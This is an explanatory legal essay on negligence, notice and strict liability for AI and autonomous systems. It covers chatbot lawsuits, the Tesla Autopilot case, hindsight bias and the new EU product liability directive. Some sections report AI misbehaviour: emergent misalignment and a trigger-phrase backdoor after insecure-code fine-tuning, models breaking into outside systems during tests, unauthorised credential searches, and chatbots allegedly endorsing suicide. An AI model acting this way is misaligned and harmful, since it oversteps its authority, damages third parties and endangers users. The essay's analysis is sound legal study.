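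The order is also limited because the judge had to take Garcia's allegations as true at that stage, so she decided only that there would be a duty if the facts were as Garcia said. Many of Garcia's complaints concerned design, such as the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms, and a jury would have had to decide whether these were careless. Before one could, Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle this and several similar cases. Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the court filings. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court then dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case for good cause.

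Courts have since faced a growing number of claims against OpenAI. California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), an order of 3 February, consolidated some of them. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts twelve, in which the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and did other psychological harm. In April a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to halt a suit over ChatGPT's alleged role in two deaths, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Courthouse News reports that the claims in that suit include negligent design and negligent failure to warn, but the judge was deciding whether the suit should wait for a similar case in a state court. Neither ruling decided what duty, if any,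 OpenAI owed.

Even a plaintiff who establishes a duty may lose for other reasons. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) expects the negligence claims to depend largely on causation, which is especially hard to prove in cases of suicide because so many things can contribute to it. A commentary from the think tank AEI says that most of the claims would probably fail if courts decided that the constitutional right to free speech protects what chatbots write. Judge Conway had said only that, at that early stage, she was "not prepared to hold" that Character.AI's output was speech.

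Another central issue in these disputes, according to an article from George Mason University (2026), is whether chatbot companies have a duty to identify likely misuse and users with bad intentions. In one such case, before a federal court in Florida, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the man who carried out a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI responded that it could not have known what he was planning and had no duty to warn anyone in a way that could have prevented the shooting.

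OpenAI's argument about what it knew is about whether it could foresee this particular harm. Courts are generally reluctant to hold one person responsible for another's crime, and the argument may be a good answer to the charge that the company should have called the police about this user. It is weaker against the charge that OpenAI released a product without reasonable safeguards when some users would foreseeably use it to plan violence. If the court reasons as Judge Conway did, it could accept that OpenAI knew nothing of the man's plans and still find that it owed a duty. The plaintiff would then have to show which safeguard was missing, why a careful company would have had it, and that it would have made a difference in this man's case.

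## When a failure becomes foreseeable: notice and hindsight

The factory in *Doughty* won its case because nobody knew before the accident that the cover on its cyanide bath would give off steam. Later experiments showed that it would. If a second factory had read about those experiments, kept the same kind of cover and burned a workman a year later, it would almost certainly have lost, even though the two accidents would have been identical. So whether a harm is foreseeable depends partly on who had to foresee it and when.

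A defendant has notice of a kind of failure if it knew or should have known about it. Lawyers call this actual notice if the defendant had the relevant information, and constructive notice if a careful person in the defendant's position would have had it. The maker of Tom's lifting robot has actual notice of rough lifts once someone there reads a complaint about them. It has constructive notice if complaints sit in an unopened inbox, or if it never ran an ordinary trial that would have revealed the problem.

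A care home manager may hear of one rough lift in ten years, while the robot's maker hears of dozens a year. The maker should also follow research on its own technology, which nobody expects of the manager. A maker that can't alter its robots after selling them can act only on what it knows by the day of sale. One that can update them or switch them off remotely decides every day to leave them running, so what it learns after release counts too.

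### A surprise for the specialists

Some failures surprise even the people whose job is to look for them. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight questions the researchers had selected, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice to someone who was bored. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. On a wider set of questions, the retrained model's rate was about 6%.

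Models trained on secure code behaved normally. So did a model trained on insecure code that the users in the examples had requested for a computer security class. The insecure code alone therefore didn't cause the change. It seems to have mattered that the assistant in the original examples was hiding something from its users.

Before publishing, the team showed AI safety researchers a long list of possible results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. By the team's account, the researchers found the real results highly surprising. This is better evidence than a judgment made afterwards, because the researchers didn't yet know which results were real.

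Suppose a software company trains a chatbot on its own old code, which is full of security holes, and the chatbot gives a customer dangerous advice. In January 2025 the company could truthfully have said that even specialists didn't expect bad code to have this effect. A year later it could no longer say so, because the effect was well known. Other researchers had also produced it in much smaller models and by training on bad medical advice, so a careful company would have checked for it.

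Even in January 2025, though, the company might have had trouble defending itself. If a fifth of the answers to some sort of question are bad, anyone who asks ten such questions has about an 89% chance of seeing at least one bad answer. At the 6% rate, fifty questions give about a 95% chance. The company didn't need a theory of why insecure code makes a chatbot hostile. It only had to talk to the chatbot for an afternoon before selling it. (This wouldn't have worked on another version, which the researchers trained to write insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. It gave misaligned answers only when the phrase was there.)

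Researchers had also known since 2023 that further training, even on harmless data, can make a model more willing to obey harmful requests. Whether that counted as notice depends on how generally one describes the failure. "Further training made the model less safe" describes both a model that obeys a user who wants something harmful and one that volunteers harm to a user who doesn't. But these are different failures, perhaps very different ones, and a court could reasonably have decided either way in early 2025.

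### Break-ins during tests

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers announced that models under test had got into other people's computer systems. OpenAI was the first, announcing the incident that involved Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) followed nine days later and encouraged other developers to search their own records. CNN reported Meta's case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and The Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions one more incident, from the UK's AI Security Institute.

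| Made public in 2026 | By | What happened during testing |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI | Several models broke out of an isolated environment |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Claude models entered the systems of three organisations |
| 4 August | AI Security Institute | Claude Mythos 5, which had internet access on purpose, took unauthorised actions online |
| August | Meta | A model entered another company's systems |
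| September | Anthropic | A fourth incident came to light, from January 2026 |
| September | Google | Gemini entered the systems of three companies |

The dates in this table are those of the announcements, but whether OpenAI's announcement gave the other companies notice depends on when they ran their tests. Anthropic found its cases by searching the records of tests it had already run, so OpenAI's announcement almost certainly came too late to prevent them. The same may be true of Meta and Google. If either ran its test after July without first checking that the environment was sealed, it would have a much weaker excuse.

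Anthropic did have an earlier warning in its own files. According to the longer assessment it published in September 2026, all four of its incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions in these tests told the model it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and the other three involved newer models, so they presumably came later. Anyone who had read the January record properly would have learned that the partner's environment was open and could have closed the connection.

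Nobody read the record until August. Whether an unread record gives its owner notice depends on whether a careful company would have read it. Anthropic has far too many records for people to read, but it later searched about 481 million of them by machine, beginning with simple signs of internet access such as web addresses. A company that tells models to attack targets with their usual safeguards off has an obvious reason to run such searches regularly. But Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, missed the January incident even though it was looking for incidents of that kind.

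Anthropic had also published warnings in its system cards, the reports it issues on new models. These described milder recklessness, such as an earlier model searching for users' credentials without authorisation. The company's tests before release did not anticipate the break-ins, but it regards them as more serious cases of familiar problems, not as a new kind of misalignment. That statement could be used against it in a negligence case. The boy in *Hughes* won although his burns were far worse than anyone would have expected, because burns were a foreseeable kind of injury. A claimant could make the same argument about a model that was known to overstep in minor ways and then did so seriously.

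How a company explains a failure also affects what it has notice of. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards believing this, despite considerable evidence against it, and that the models had been reckless. An operational failure gives a company notice that it should seal its test environments, whereas recklessness in a model gives it notice of a risk wherever the model works, although Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

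Anthropic now also has rough estimates of how often such behavior occurs. When it recreated part of the worst incident in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models always said first that the environment was simulated, and this time they were right, so the figures may not apply to real systems. Still, a developer that runs one of these models today in a test environment that isn't fully isolated could hardly call a break-in unforeseeable.

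### The crashes before McGee's

Courts have to decide how closely an earlier failure must resemble a later one before it counts as notice. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the later failure was a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving his Model S using Autopilot, which steers and controls the speed but needs the driver to watch the road. As Insurance Journal (2026) describes it, he dropped his phone, bent to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. The car hit a parked SUV while Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. She died, and he was severely injured.

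Angulo and the family of Benavides Leon sued Tesla and wanted to tell the jury about earlier Autopilot crashes. Tesla objected that these crashes were too different from McGee's. Unlike McGee, no driver in the three crashes the plaintiffs described in detail had been pressing the accelerator or had briefly looked away to pick something up. None had his hands on the wheel, and none hit a vehicle parked sideways off the road.

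Judge Beth Bloom let the jury hear about all three earlier crashes. In the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Order on Admissibility of Other Accidents* (2025), she asked whether the crashes were similar enough for jurors to infer that Tesla could foresee "this type of" incident. One driver had been watching a film, one had been asleep, and the third was distracted for an unknown reason. But all three had stopped paying attention although Autopilot was supposed to monitor them, and the judge found that this tended to show Tesla knew the monitoring didn't work well enough. She left jurors to decide how much the differences mattered.

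Courts require less similarity when a claimant uses an earlier accident to show notice than when she uses it to show what caused the later one. They have said so in several cases listed with the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Reconsideration* (2025). The distinction makes sense. The fact that another driver fell asleep in 2018 is not evidence that McGee did, but it gives a carmaker good reason to think about what else drivers might do when the car seems to be driving itself. The lower requirement for notice helps people injured by learning systems, because those systems seldom fail in exactly the same way twice.

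Information that gives a company notice may still never reach the jury. Judge Bloom at first excluded evidence of every other crash because the plaintiffs hadn't shown enough similarity, and a week later she reconsidered only part of that ruling. She also excluded the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports, because the court held that federal law bars them from civil cases. Congress wanted the Board to write freely, without worrying about who might use its reports in a lawsuit.

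Tesla also had information about McGee himself. In the three months he had owned the car, he had 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). After a strikeout he would often pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and resume using Autopilot. On his last drive he had already had one strikeout and was one warning away from another. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use of the system. It couldn't have known that he would drop his phone at that junction, but this is about as close as a carmaker is likely to get to foreseeing a particular harm.

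Most of this evidence was about drivers, not what the software would do. Makers who cannot predict a learning system's next mistake may still have excellent evidence of how people behave once they have begun to trust it. Tesla's manual told drivers to pay full attention and to use automatic steering only on highways and limited-access roads, but the car let them switch it on elsewhere. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that Autopilot deaths had repeatedly involved use on unsuitable roads since 2016.

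In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) puts the damages at $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. The claims at trial were defective design and failure to warn, not negligence, but notice mattered to them too. In February 2026 Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida's attorney general, supported by Alabama and Georgia, has asked the appeals court to throw the verdict out. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

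The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports Tesla. Its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the verdict departs from Florida law and will discourage companies from developing safer products. In support, it quotes a Florida statute that requires courts to judge a design by what people knew when the company made the product, not by what they knew when someone was injured. The plaintiffs said the car should have had a camera to watch the driver, a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, and automatic braking for hazards outside its lane. According to the brief, none of these was standard in 2019, and the braking might have made cars stop for hazards that weren't there.

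One of the three earlier crashes happened only a few months before McGee's. He had owned his car for three months, so that crash may have come too late to affect how Tesla built it, but the 2016 crash happened early enough. Industry custom doesn't settle what Tesla should have done with what it knew. If other carmakers had no cameras to monitor their drivers, that may be because they hadn't had the same crashes.

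### Who has a reason to look

Tesla argued that McGee should have prevented the crash, and he agreed that he could have. In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, a 2026 draft article, Rane argues that companies use this defence much too freely. Her paradox is that ordinary people can't anticipate how AI systems will fail, while the makers could with enough time and money but have the least reason to try.

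Rane argues that people predict one another fairly well because they share bodies, upbringings and much common sense. When a machine talks fluently, people assume that it understands things as a fluent person would, but it may not. Her example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car had not learned that people sometimes cross the road where there is no crossing, which any human driver knows. The only way to find such gaps is to study each system's behaviour, and usually only its maker has the access to do that thoroughly.

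The law of notice can further discourage makers from looking for faults. A company that finds a fault has to fix it or risk a lawsuit in which its own test results are the main evidence, while a company that never looked can say it didn't know. Constructive notice is supposed to defeat that defence by treating the company as knowing what it should have found, but the victim then has to show what a proper test would have revealed without being able to run one.

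Rane would change who has to prove what. She proposes four presumptions, two for regulators and two for courts:

- People will wrongly credit AI systems with human qualities.
- Makers need incentives to test for safety and to share what they find.
- AI behaviour is fundamentally different from human behaviour, and less predictable.
- AI should not be used where its decisions have a significant possibility of harming people.

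Under these presumptions, courts would treat AI behaviour as "foreseeably unforeseeable" until the maker showed otherwise. A maker could rebut them by publishing thorough studies of its system's behaviour, having outsiders test it on a fair sample of real uses, letting them check the data and code, and submitting to a review before anyone put the system to a new use. The maker of Tom's robot would then have to start by producing its trial results instead of saying that nobody could have predicted the accident.

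This is an attractive way to stop ignorance from being an advantage, but parts of it go too far. Rane's claim that the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini publish no testing of how their systems might go wrong is false for Anthropic, which described the milder recklessness in its system cards, and for OpenAI, which has published forecasts of its models' misbehaviour. She could fairly reply that the companies choose what to publish, and that Anthropic's tests missed the worst of the recklessness.

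The presumption against using AI where it might hurt people is harder to defend. It would apply even to software that finds more tumours than doctors do. The maker could rebut it by being open and testing properly, but Rane's list does not include whether patients would be worse off without the software.

Rane also suggests that a company might be less responsible for an accident if it had shared its test data, because sharing makes the danger more foreseeable to other people. This works if those people can act on the data, as in her example of a city that keeps a car off streets full of pedestrians. But Benavides Leon was standing beside a parked car, and published data about Autopilot would not have helped her. In a case like hers, a company that publishes a danger and then does nothing about it has mainly proved that it knew.

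Finally, Rane is confident that a company's internal tests would reveal a car's trouble with jaywalkers long before the car reached the road. They might well, but knowing about the crash also makes this easy to believe.

### The flood at Duluth

People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, and negligence cases are highly vulnerable to it because people sue only after something has gone wrong. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) measured its effect in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*.

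Seventy-six Stanford students watched slides and listened to about half an hour of recorded testimony in a story based on *Kinsman Transit*, a case about drifting ships and a flooded river. In the story, the city of Duluth had built a drawbridge and had to decide whether to pay an operator through the winter, when no ships came. Ice or a loose boat might lodge under the bridge and flood the land upstream, which an operator could prevent by raising the bridge. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do $1 million of damage, so under Learned Hand's formula the city should hire an operator if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%.

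One group heard this as a planning meeting and decided whether to hire the operator. A second group heard the same evidence as a trial, in which the city had hired nobody, a barge had jammed under the bridge in the first winter, and a flooded bakery was suing. The judge told them to use only what the city had known when it made its decision. A third group heard the same trial, but the judge also warned them about hindsight and asked them to think of all the ways things might have gone differently.

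| Group | Said the city should have an operator, or was liable for not having one |
|---|---|
| Planning meeting | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Trial | 15 of 26 (57.7%) |
| Trial with a warning about hindsight | 14 of 25 (56.0%) |

Three quarters of the people who didn't know about the flood thought the precaution wasn't worth the cost, while most of those who did know thought the city was negligent for not taking it. The trial groups also gave higher estimates of the chance of a flood. The judge's warning made practically no difference.

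The planners' answer looks better than the other group's. The river had reached dangerous levels in 5 of the previous 60 years, or about 8%, and had never risen as high as the bridge. A flood would usually also have required something to jam under the bridge. However, Kamin and Rachlinski allow that people may also underestimate dangers that haven't happened yet.

The experiment has some weaknesses. The participants were students who decided alone, whereas jurors deliberate, and nobody told the trial groups that the bakery had to prove its case. A trial may also make people more inclined to blame somebody. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* separates hindsight bias from outcome bias, the tendency to assume that whoever caused an accident was careless. The trial groups may have had some of both. But real defendants face trials too, so the city would have been at a disadvantage whatever the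 cause.

No known method removes hindsight bias completely. It persists when people are told to try harder, rewarded for unbiased answers or warned about it. Kamin and Rachlinski report that it shrinks somewhat when people have to write down reasons why things might have turned out differently, and they suggest verdict forms that require jurors to do this. Participants in their own study only had to think about such reasons. Courts could also split a trial so that jurors judge the precautions before they learn what happened, but it would be hard to hide that there had been an accident.

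However, changing your mind after an accident is not always a bias. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, argues that courts have never worked out systematically when an outcome is evidence of how likely it was. Suppose you think there is a 75% chance that the bridge floods in 4% of years, and a 25% chance that it floods in 20% of them. Your overall estimate is 8% a year, so you wouldn't hire the operator. Then the bridge floods in the first winter. A flood is much more likely if the true rate is 20%, so your estimate should rise to 14%. You would now hire the operator, and neither decision would be a mistake.

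This doesn't make the city negligent, because it had to decide before the flood. But if a proper survey of the river would have shown that the rate was 20%, the flood is some evidence of what the city would have learned from one. Similarly, if a robot injures someone in its first week, the injury suggests that the rate may be higher than the maker thought, and is a reason to ask how the maker arrived at its figure.

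Hindsight bias has the least effect when a maker has written down what it expected. If the maker of a thousand robots recorded before release that it expected about 36 injuries a year, nobody has to reconstruct later what it could have foreseen. The record protects a maker whose estimate was careful, and it is very damaging to one that expected the injuries and left out a cheap precaution. For a kind of harm that nobody had listed, a court might copy the method of the survey about insecure code. It could give independent specialists the maker's file as it stood on the day of release, along with a list of possible accidents that includes the one that happened, and ask which of them they would have guarded against.

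## Liability without fault: known risk, unknown instance

The maker of a thousand lifting robots could measure their injury rate, take every sensible precaution and still expect 36 injuries a year. An injured person who sued for negligence would probably lose, because the maker took reasonable care. Under strict liability, the injured person wouldn't have to prove carelessness. What the maker could foresee would still matter in several ways, but the test is nearly always whether it could foresee that kind of harm, not the particular injury.

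### Infected blood

In the High Court case *A and Others v The National Blood Authority and Others* (2001), 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions or blood products sued the bodies that supplied blood to hospitals in England and Wales. Doctors had known since the 1970s that some donated blood carried a hepatitis that was neither type A nor type B, but for years no test could detect it. The suppliers therefore knew that some bags would infect people, but at first they could not tell which.

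The claimants relied on the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which put a 1985 European directive into British law. Under the Act, a producer pays for damage done by a defective product, and a product is defective if it isn't as safe as people generally are entitled to expect. Mr Justice Burton rejected the suppliers' argument that nobody is entitled to expect the impossible. According to Mondaq's *Hepatitis C Judgment*, he held that it didn't matter whether the suppliers could have avoided the infection, so it was wrong to consider what tests they could or should have used. The public expected clean blood, and nobody had told patients about the risk that doctors knew of.

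The suppliers also relied on the development risks defence, which excuses a producer if scientific and technical knowledge at the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. They said nobody could have discovered the virus in a particular bag. As CMS's *The Hepatitis C case* explains, the judge replied that the risk was known, and that it didn't matter whether anyone could detect the defect in individual products. He thought the defence existed for unknown dangers. It would be odd if a producer that knew of a danger could go on supplying the product at its customers' risk, just because it couldn't say which of them would be hurt. Such a defect might qualify for the defence until accessible research revealed it, but not afterwards.

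Germany's highest civil court had reached much the same result in 1995, in a case about a mineral water bottle that burst because of a tiny crack.

The suppliers knew that a small share of the blood would make patients ill, but not which bags. Burton didn't find that they should have stopped supplying it. Patients who need blood usually need it badly, and supplying it may well have been right. Strict liability allows a court to accept this and still make the supplier compensate the patients who received the bad bags.

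### Is a robot like a bag of blood?

The judge's treatment of the defence applies well to learning systems. A maker that knows its robots sometimes pull too hard can't escape liability by showing that no test would have predicted the accident with the gesture and the lawnmower. Burton in effect described the defect as infection with hepatitis rather than the presence of the virus in a particular bag, and the matching description of the robot's defect is that it sometimes pulls too hard.

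Burton's treatment of defectiveness applies less well to Tom's accident. Burton called infected bags non-standard because they differed from the other bags. But a frozen robot is the same as every other robot of its model, including those that never hurt anybody. Tom's accident was unusual because of the situation, so Tom would have to show that the whole model was less safe than people are entitled to expect. A robot that has learned a bad habit from one resident is much more like an infected bag, because it has become different from the others.

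Later English judges have also moved away from Burton's view that avoidability is irrelevant. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016) and *Gee v DePuy* (2018), both about artificial hips, the High Court accepted that the cost and difficulty of making a product safer can affect how much safety people are entitled to expect. A maker that tested thoroughly and found no safer design could therefore raise this in its defence, even though Tom's claim doesn't depend on carelessness.

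Patients didn't know that the blood might be infected, but most chatbot users know that chatbots make things up. An i-law commentary on the judgment suggests that people can expect less than complete safety only where a danger is well known and socially accepted, as with knives, alcohol and tobacco. A chatbot's maker might argue that invented court cases are now such a danger. That argument wouldn't help the maker of a lifting robot much. Everyone accepts that knives cut because they would be useless otherwise, but a lifting robot can be useful without wrenching anyone's shoulder.

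### The new European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the 1985 directive for products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Its definition of a product includes software, which ends an old dispute. The recitals, printed in the Council of the EU's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), mention AI systems by name. (Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs in front of a directive's articles. They guide courts but don't create duties by themselves.)

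Suppose that Tom lives in Germany and his care home buys a robot that came on the market in 2027. He would have to prove that the robot was defective, that he was injured, and that the defect caused the injury. As before, a defective product is one that lacks the safety a person is entitled to expect, or that the law requires. The court has to consider all the circumstances, and the Directive lists some of them:

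- reasonably foreseeable use of the product
- the reasonably foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it
- the effect of any ability to go on learning after release
- the specific needs of the people it is meant for

The drafters attached "reasonably foreseeable" to the use and to the other products but not to the learning. A maker can therefore argue that nobody could have foreseen how a care home would use its robot, but under the clause on learning it can't make the same argument about what the robot would learn.

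One recital goes further and provides that a manufacturer that gives its product "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable when that behaviour hurts somebody. This is close to Abungu's argument that developers choose unpredictability, but the recital doesn't require the choice to have been careless. Tom would still have to show that the robot wasn't safe enough, because the recital concerns how to assess a product's safety and doesn't make every harmful surprise a defect.

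The Directive makes this easier. If Tom's claim is plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and will presume a defect if the maker doesn't. The court will also presume a defect if he shows that an obvious malfunction hurt him in ordinary use. The recitals' example is an exploding glass bottle, and a robot that nearly pulls a man's arms out while helping him stand up looks fairly similar. If technical complexity still makes his case excessively difficult to prove, he only has to show that the robot was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused his injury, without explaining how the robot works inside. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

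### Two defences and the power to update

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it released the product. The manufacturer of Matthias's lift made much the same argument. The Directive rules out this defence where the defect is due to software, or a missing safety update, within the manufacturer's control, and a recital mentions machine-learning algorithms by name. A manufacturer counts as having control if it can supply updates, an ability that few manufacturers of learning systems would want to give up.

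A maker that cut off updates could say that the robot learned its bad habit later, when the maker no longer controlled it. But Tom could reply that the defect was the robot's ability to learn bad habits, which it already had on the day of sale. It would be a pity if the rule encouraged makers to cut off updates, but Tom's reply is a good reason to think they would gain little by doing so.

The state-of-knowledge defence is still available, even for software. To use it, a maker must prove that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge was "not such that the defectiveness could be discovered". According to the recitals, this means the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so the maker's own knowledge is irrelevant. This test is stricter than constructive notice, which is judged by what a careful company would have known.

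The article refers to knowledge when the product came on the market "or during the period" when the manufacturer controlled it, while the recital on the defence mentions only the period of control. If courts follow the recital, a manufacturer that can update its robots will need to show that the defect stayed undiscoverable for as long as the manufacturer could have fixed it. If a study revealed the defect two years after release, the manufacturer might then lose the defence for robots already in care homes.

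The maker also has to show that nobody could have discovered the defect, not just that nobody could explain it. Even if nobody could explain why insecure code made a chatbot hostile, its maker could have discovered the hostility by talking to it. So the defence gives little protection to makers who merely can't interpret their own models. It gives makers much more protection from liability for harms that nobody had thought to look for, such as residents slowly losing the use of their legs.

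Whether those residents could win would depend on where they live. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence entirely, while Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering products. Other countries may exclude it for specific categories of products if they can justify this in the public interest, so one could exclude it for certain learning systems.

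The law may also treat a system as newly released if continued learning makes it more dangerous and changes its original performance, purpose or type in a way that the maker's initial risk assessment didn't foresee. The ten-year limit on claims then starts again. A maker who foresaw the change can avoid this result. Some regulators similarly approve planned changes in advance.

### Where the Directive applies, and to whom

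As first published, Directive (EU) 2024/2853 covered products released after 9 December 2026, while the old directive covers products released before that date. A robot released on 9 December itself would have fallen under neither. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) changed "after 9 December" to "after 8 December".

Member states have to write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many are late. In late summer, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no visible progress. Germany's parliament voted on 8 October, as Hausding (2026) had announced in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, and the law appeared in the official gazette on 27 October. Austria still had no government bill on 4 December, according to Januschewsky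 (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*. A directive doesn't normally bind private companies until a country puts it into national law, so for a while an Austrian in Tom's position might have to rely on the old rules. Those were also strict, but their application to software was uncertain.

The Directive leaves out some of the harms discussed earlier. The resident whose cancer diagnosis the robot repeated would get nothing, because privacy infringements don't count as damage. Companies can't claim either, so the organisations that AI models broke into during tests wouldn't be compensated. It is also unclear how far the Directive covers bad advice from a chatbot, because software is a product but information isn't. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper wasn't a defective product even though it told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of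 two to five minutes.

### California's ban on one excuse

California took a much smaller step with Assembly Bill 316, written by Assemblywoman Maggy Krell and in force since January 2026. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*).

The next subsection allows the defendant to present any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability or somebody else's fault. The maker of Tom's robot couldn't argue in a Californian court that it didn't cause the harm because the robot did. It could still argue that nobody could have foreseen such an accident, that the missing force limit made no difference, or that the care home had ignored the instructions. In a negligence case, Tom would still have to prove that the maker was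 careless.

In *AB 316* (2025), an analysis written while the bill was before the legislature, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that developers may not be able to foresee how learning systems behave, so courts may struggle to apply rules that depend on foreseeability. The enacted law leaves those rules unchanged, but it stops a company from avoiding them by arguing that its machine acted as an independent person whose choices broke the causal chain between the company and the victim. The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as "narrow but targeted" and reports that some developers had tried this defence.

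In practice, the forbidden argument and the permitted one may sound very alike. "The robot decided this on its own" is no longer a defence, but a lawyer can say nearly the same thing by calling the robot's decision unforeseeable. Tom can reply to the second argument that the maker foresaw this kind of injury and had a figure for it, whereas the first was a way to avoid reaching that reply.

### Horses, sailors and explosives

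The law had rules for dangerous things that act on their own long before anyone built a learning machine. These rules can make someone pay for harm even if they were not careless, but most require some general knowledge of the danger beforehand.

| What caused the harm | What must be known or foreseeable in advance | What needn't be |
|---|---|---|
| A tiger or other dangerous species | That such animals are dangerous | Whether this tiger is |
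| A dog, horse or other ordinary animal | That this animal has the dangerous trait | What will set it off |
| An employee | Nothing, on the employer's part | The employee's wrongful act |
| An abnormally dangerous activity | That it is very risky even when everyone is careful | Which accident will happen |

The closest match to Tom's accident is an English case, *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003). Something terrified three horses one night in Devon, and they broke out of their field and ran onto a main road, where a driver hit one and was badly hurt. Nobody found out what had frightened them, and the trial judge found nothing wrong with the fence. The House of Lords still held the owners liable, by three votes to two. Horses don't normally behave like that, but they do when they are badly frightened, and the owners knew it. Makers who know that their robots behave dangerously in some unusual conditions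 are in a similar position, even if they can't list the conditions. The two dissenting judges thought the ruling made keepers of normal animals liable too easily.

American law is a little narrower for ordinary animals. An owner is strictly liable if she knows, or has reason to know, that her animal has a dangerous tendency abnormal for its kind, and only for harm that results from that tendency. If a dog known to bite trips somebody on the stairs, the victim has to prove negligence.

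Employers are liable for wrongs their staff commit in the course of their work, however carefully the employers chose and trained them. Judge Friendly, who decided *Kinsman Transit*, explained why in *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968). A drunken sailor returning to his Coast Guard ship in a floating dry dock turned some wheels on the dock's wall. This let in water, and the ship slid off its blocks. Nobody could have foreseen exactly that, but Friendly thought it was enough that sailors crossing a dock might well do some damage and were known to drink. In his view, an enterprise can't fairly disclaim responsibility for accidents "characteristic of its activities".

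Wrenched shoulders are surely characteristic of the business of lifting people with robots. But employers are normally liable only for staff who have done something wrongful, and a robot can't be negligent. A court could instead ask whether a human carer who pulled like that would have been negligent. That test would work for Tom, but not for machines that do things no person does, such as reading a million scans overnight.

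### Weil's proposal for advanced AI

Under the American Restatement (Third), an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it isn't in common use. Blasting with explosives is the standard example. A person who blasts pays for the damage, however careful he was. The court considers what was foreseeable when it classifies the activity, but doesn't require every detail of the accident to have been foreseeable.

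Gabriel Weil argued in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should apply liability without fault to the training and deployment of some advanced AI systems, because nobody yet knows how to make them reliably safe. In a negligence case, the victim has to name a precaution that the developer should have taken. If no known precaution would have worked, a careful developer pays nothing for the risk it creates, so it has no financial reason to look for a precaution that would work or to wait until somebody finds one.

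The lifting robot probably wouldn't qualify for strict liability, because one injury in 200,000 lifts is not a highly significant risk compared with that of using dynamite. Weil's argument is stronger for the models that broke into other organisations' systems during tests, since their makers now have evidence of seriously reckless behaviour by the models that they can't reliably train away. But the Restatement's rule is about physical harm, and those break-ins did none that was obvious. Common use is less of an obstacle than it seems, because only a few companies train the most capable models, even though chatbots are everywhere.

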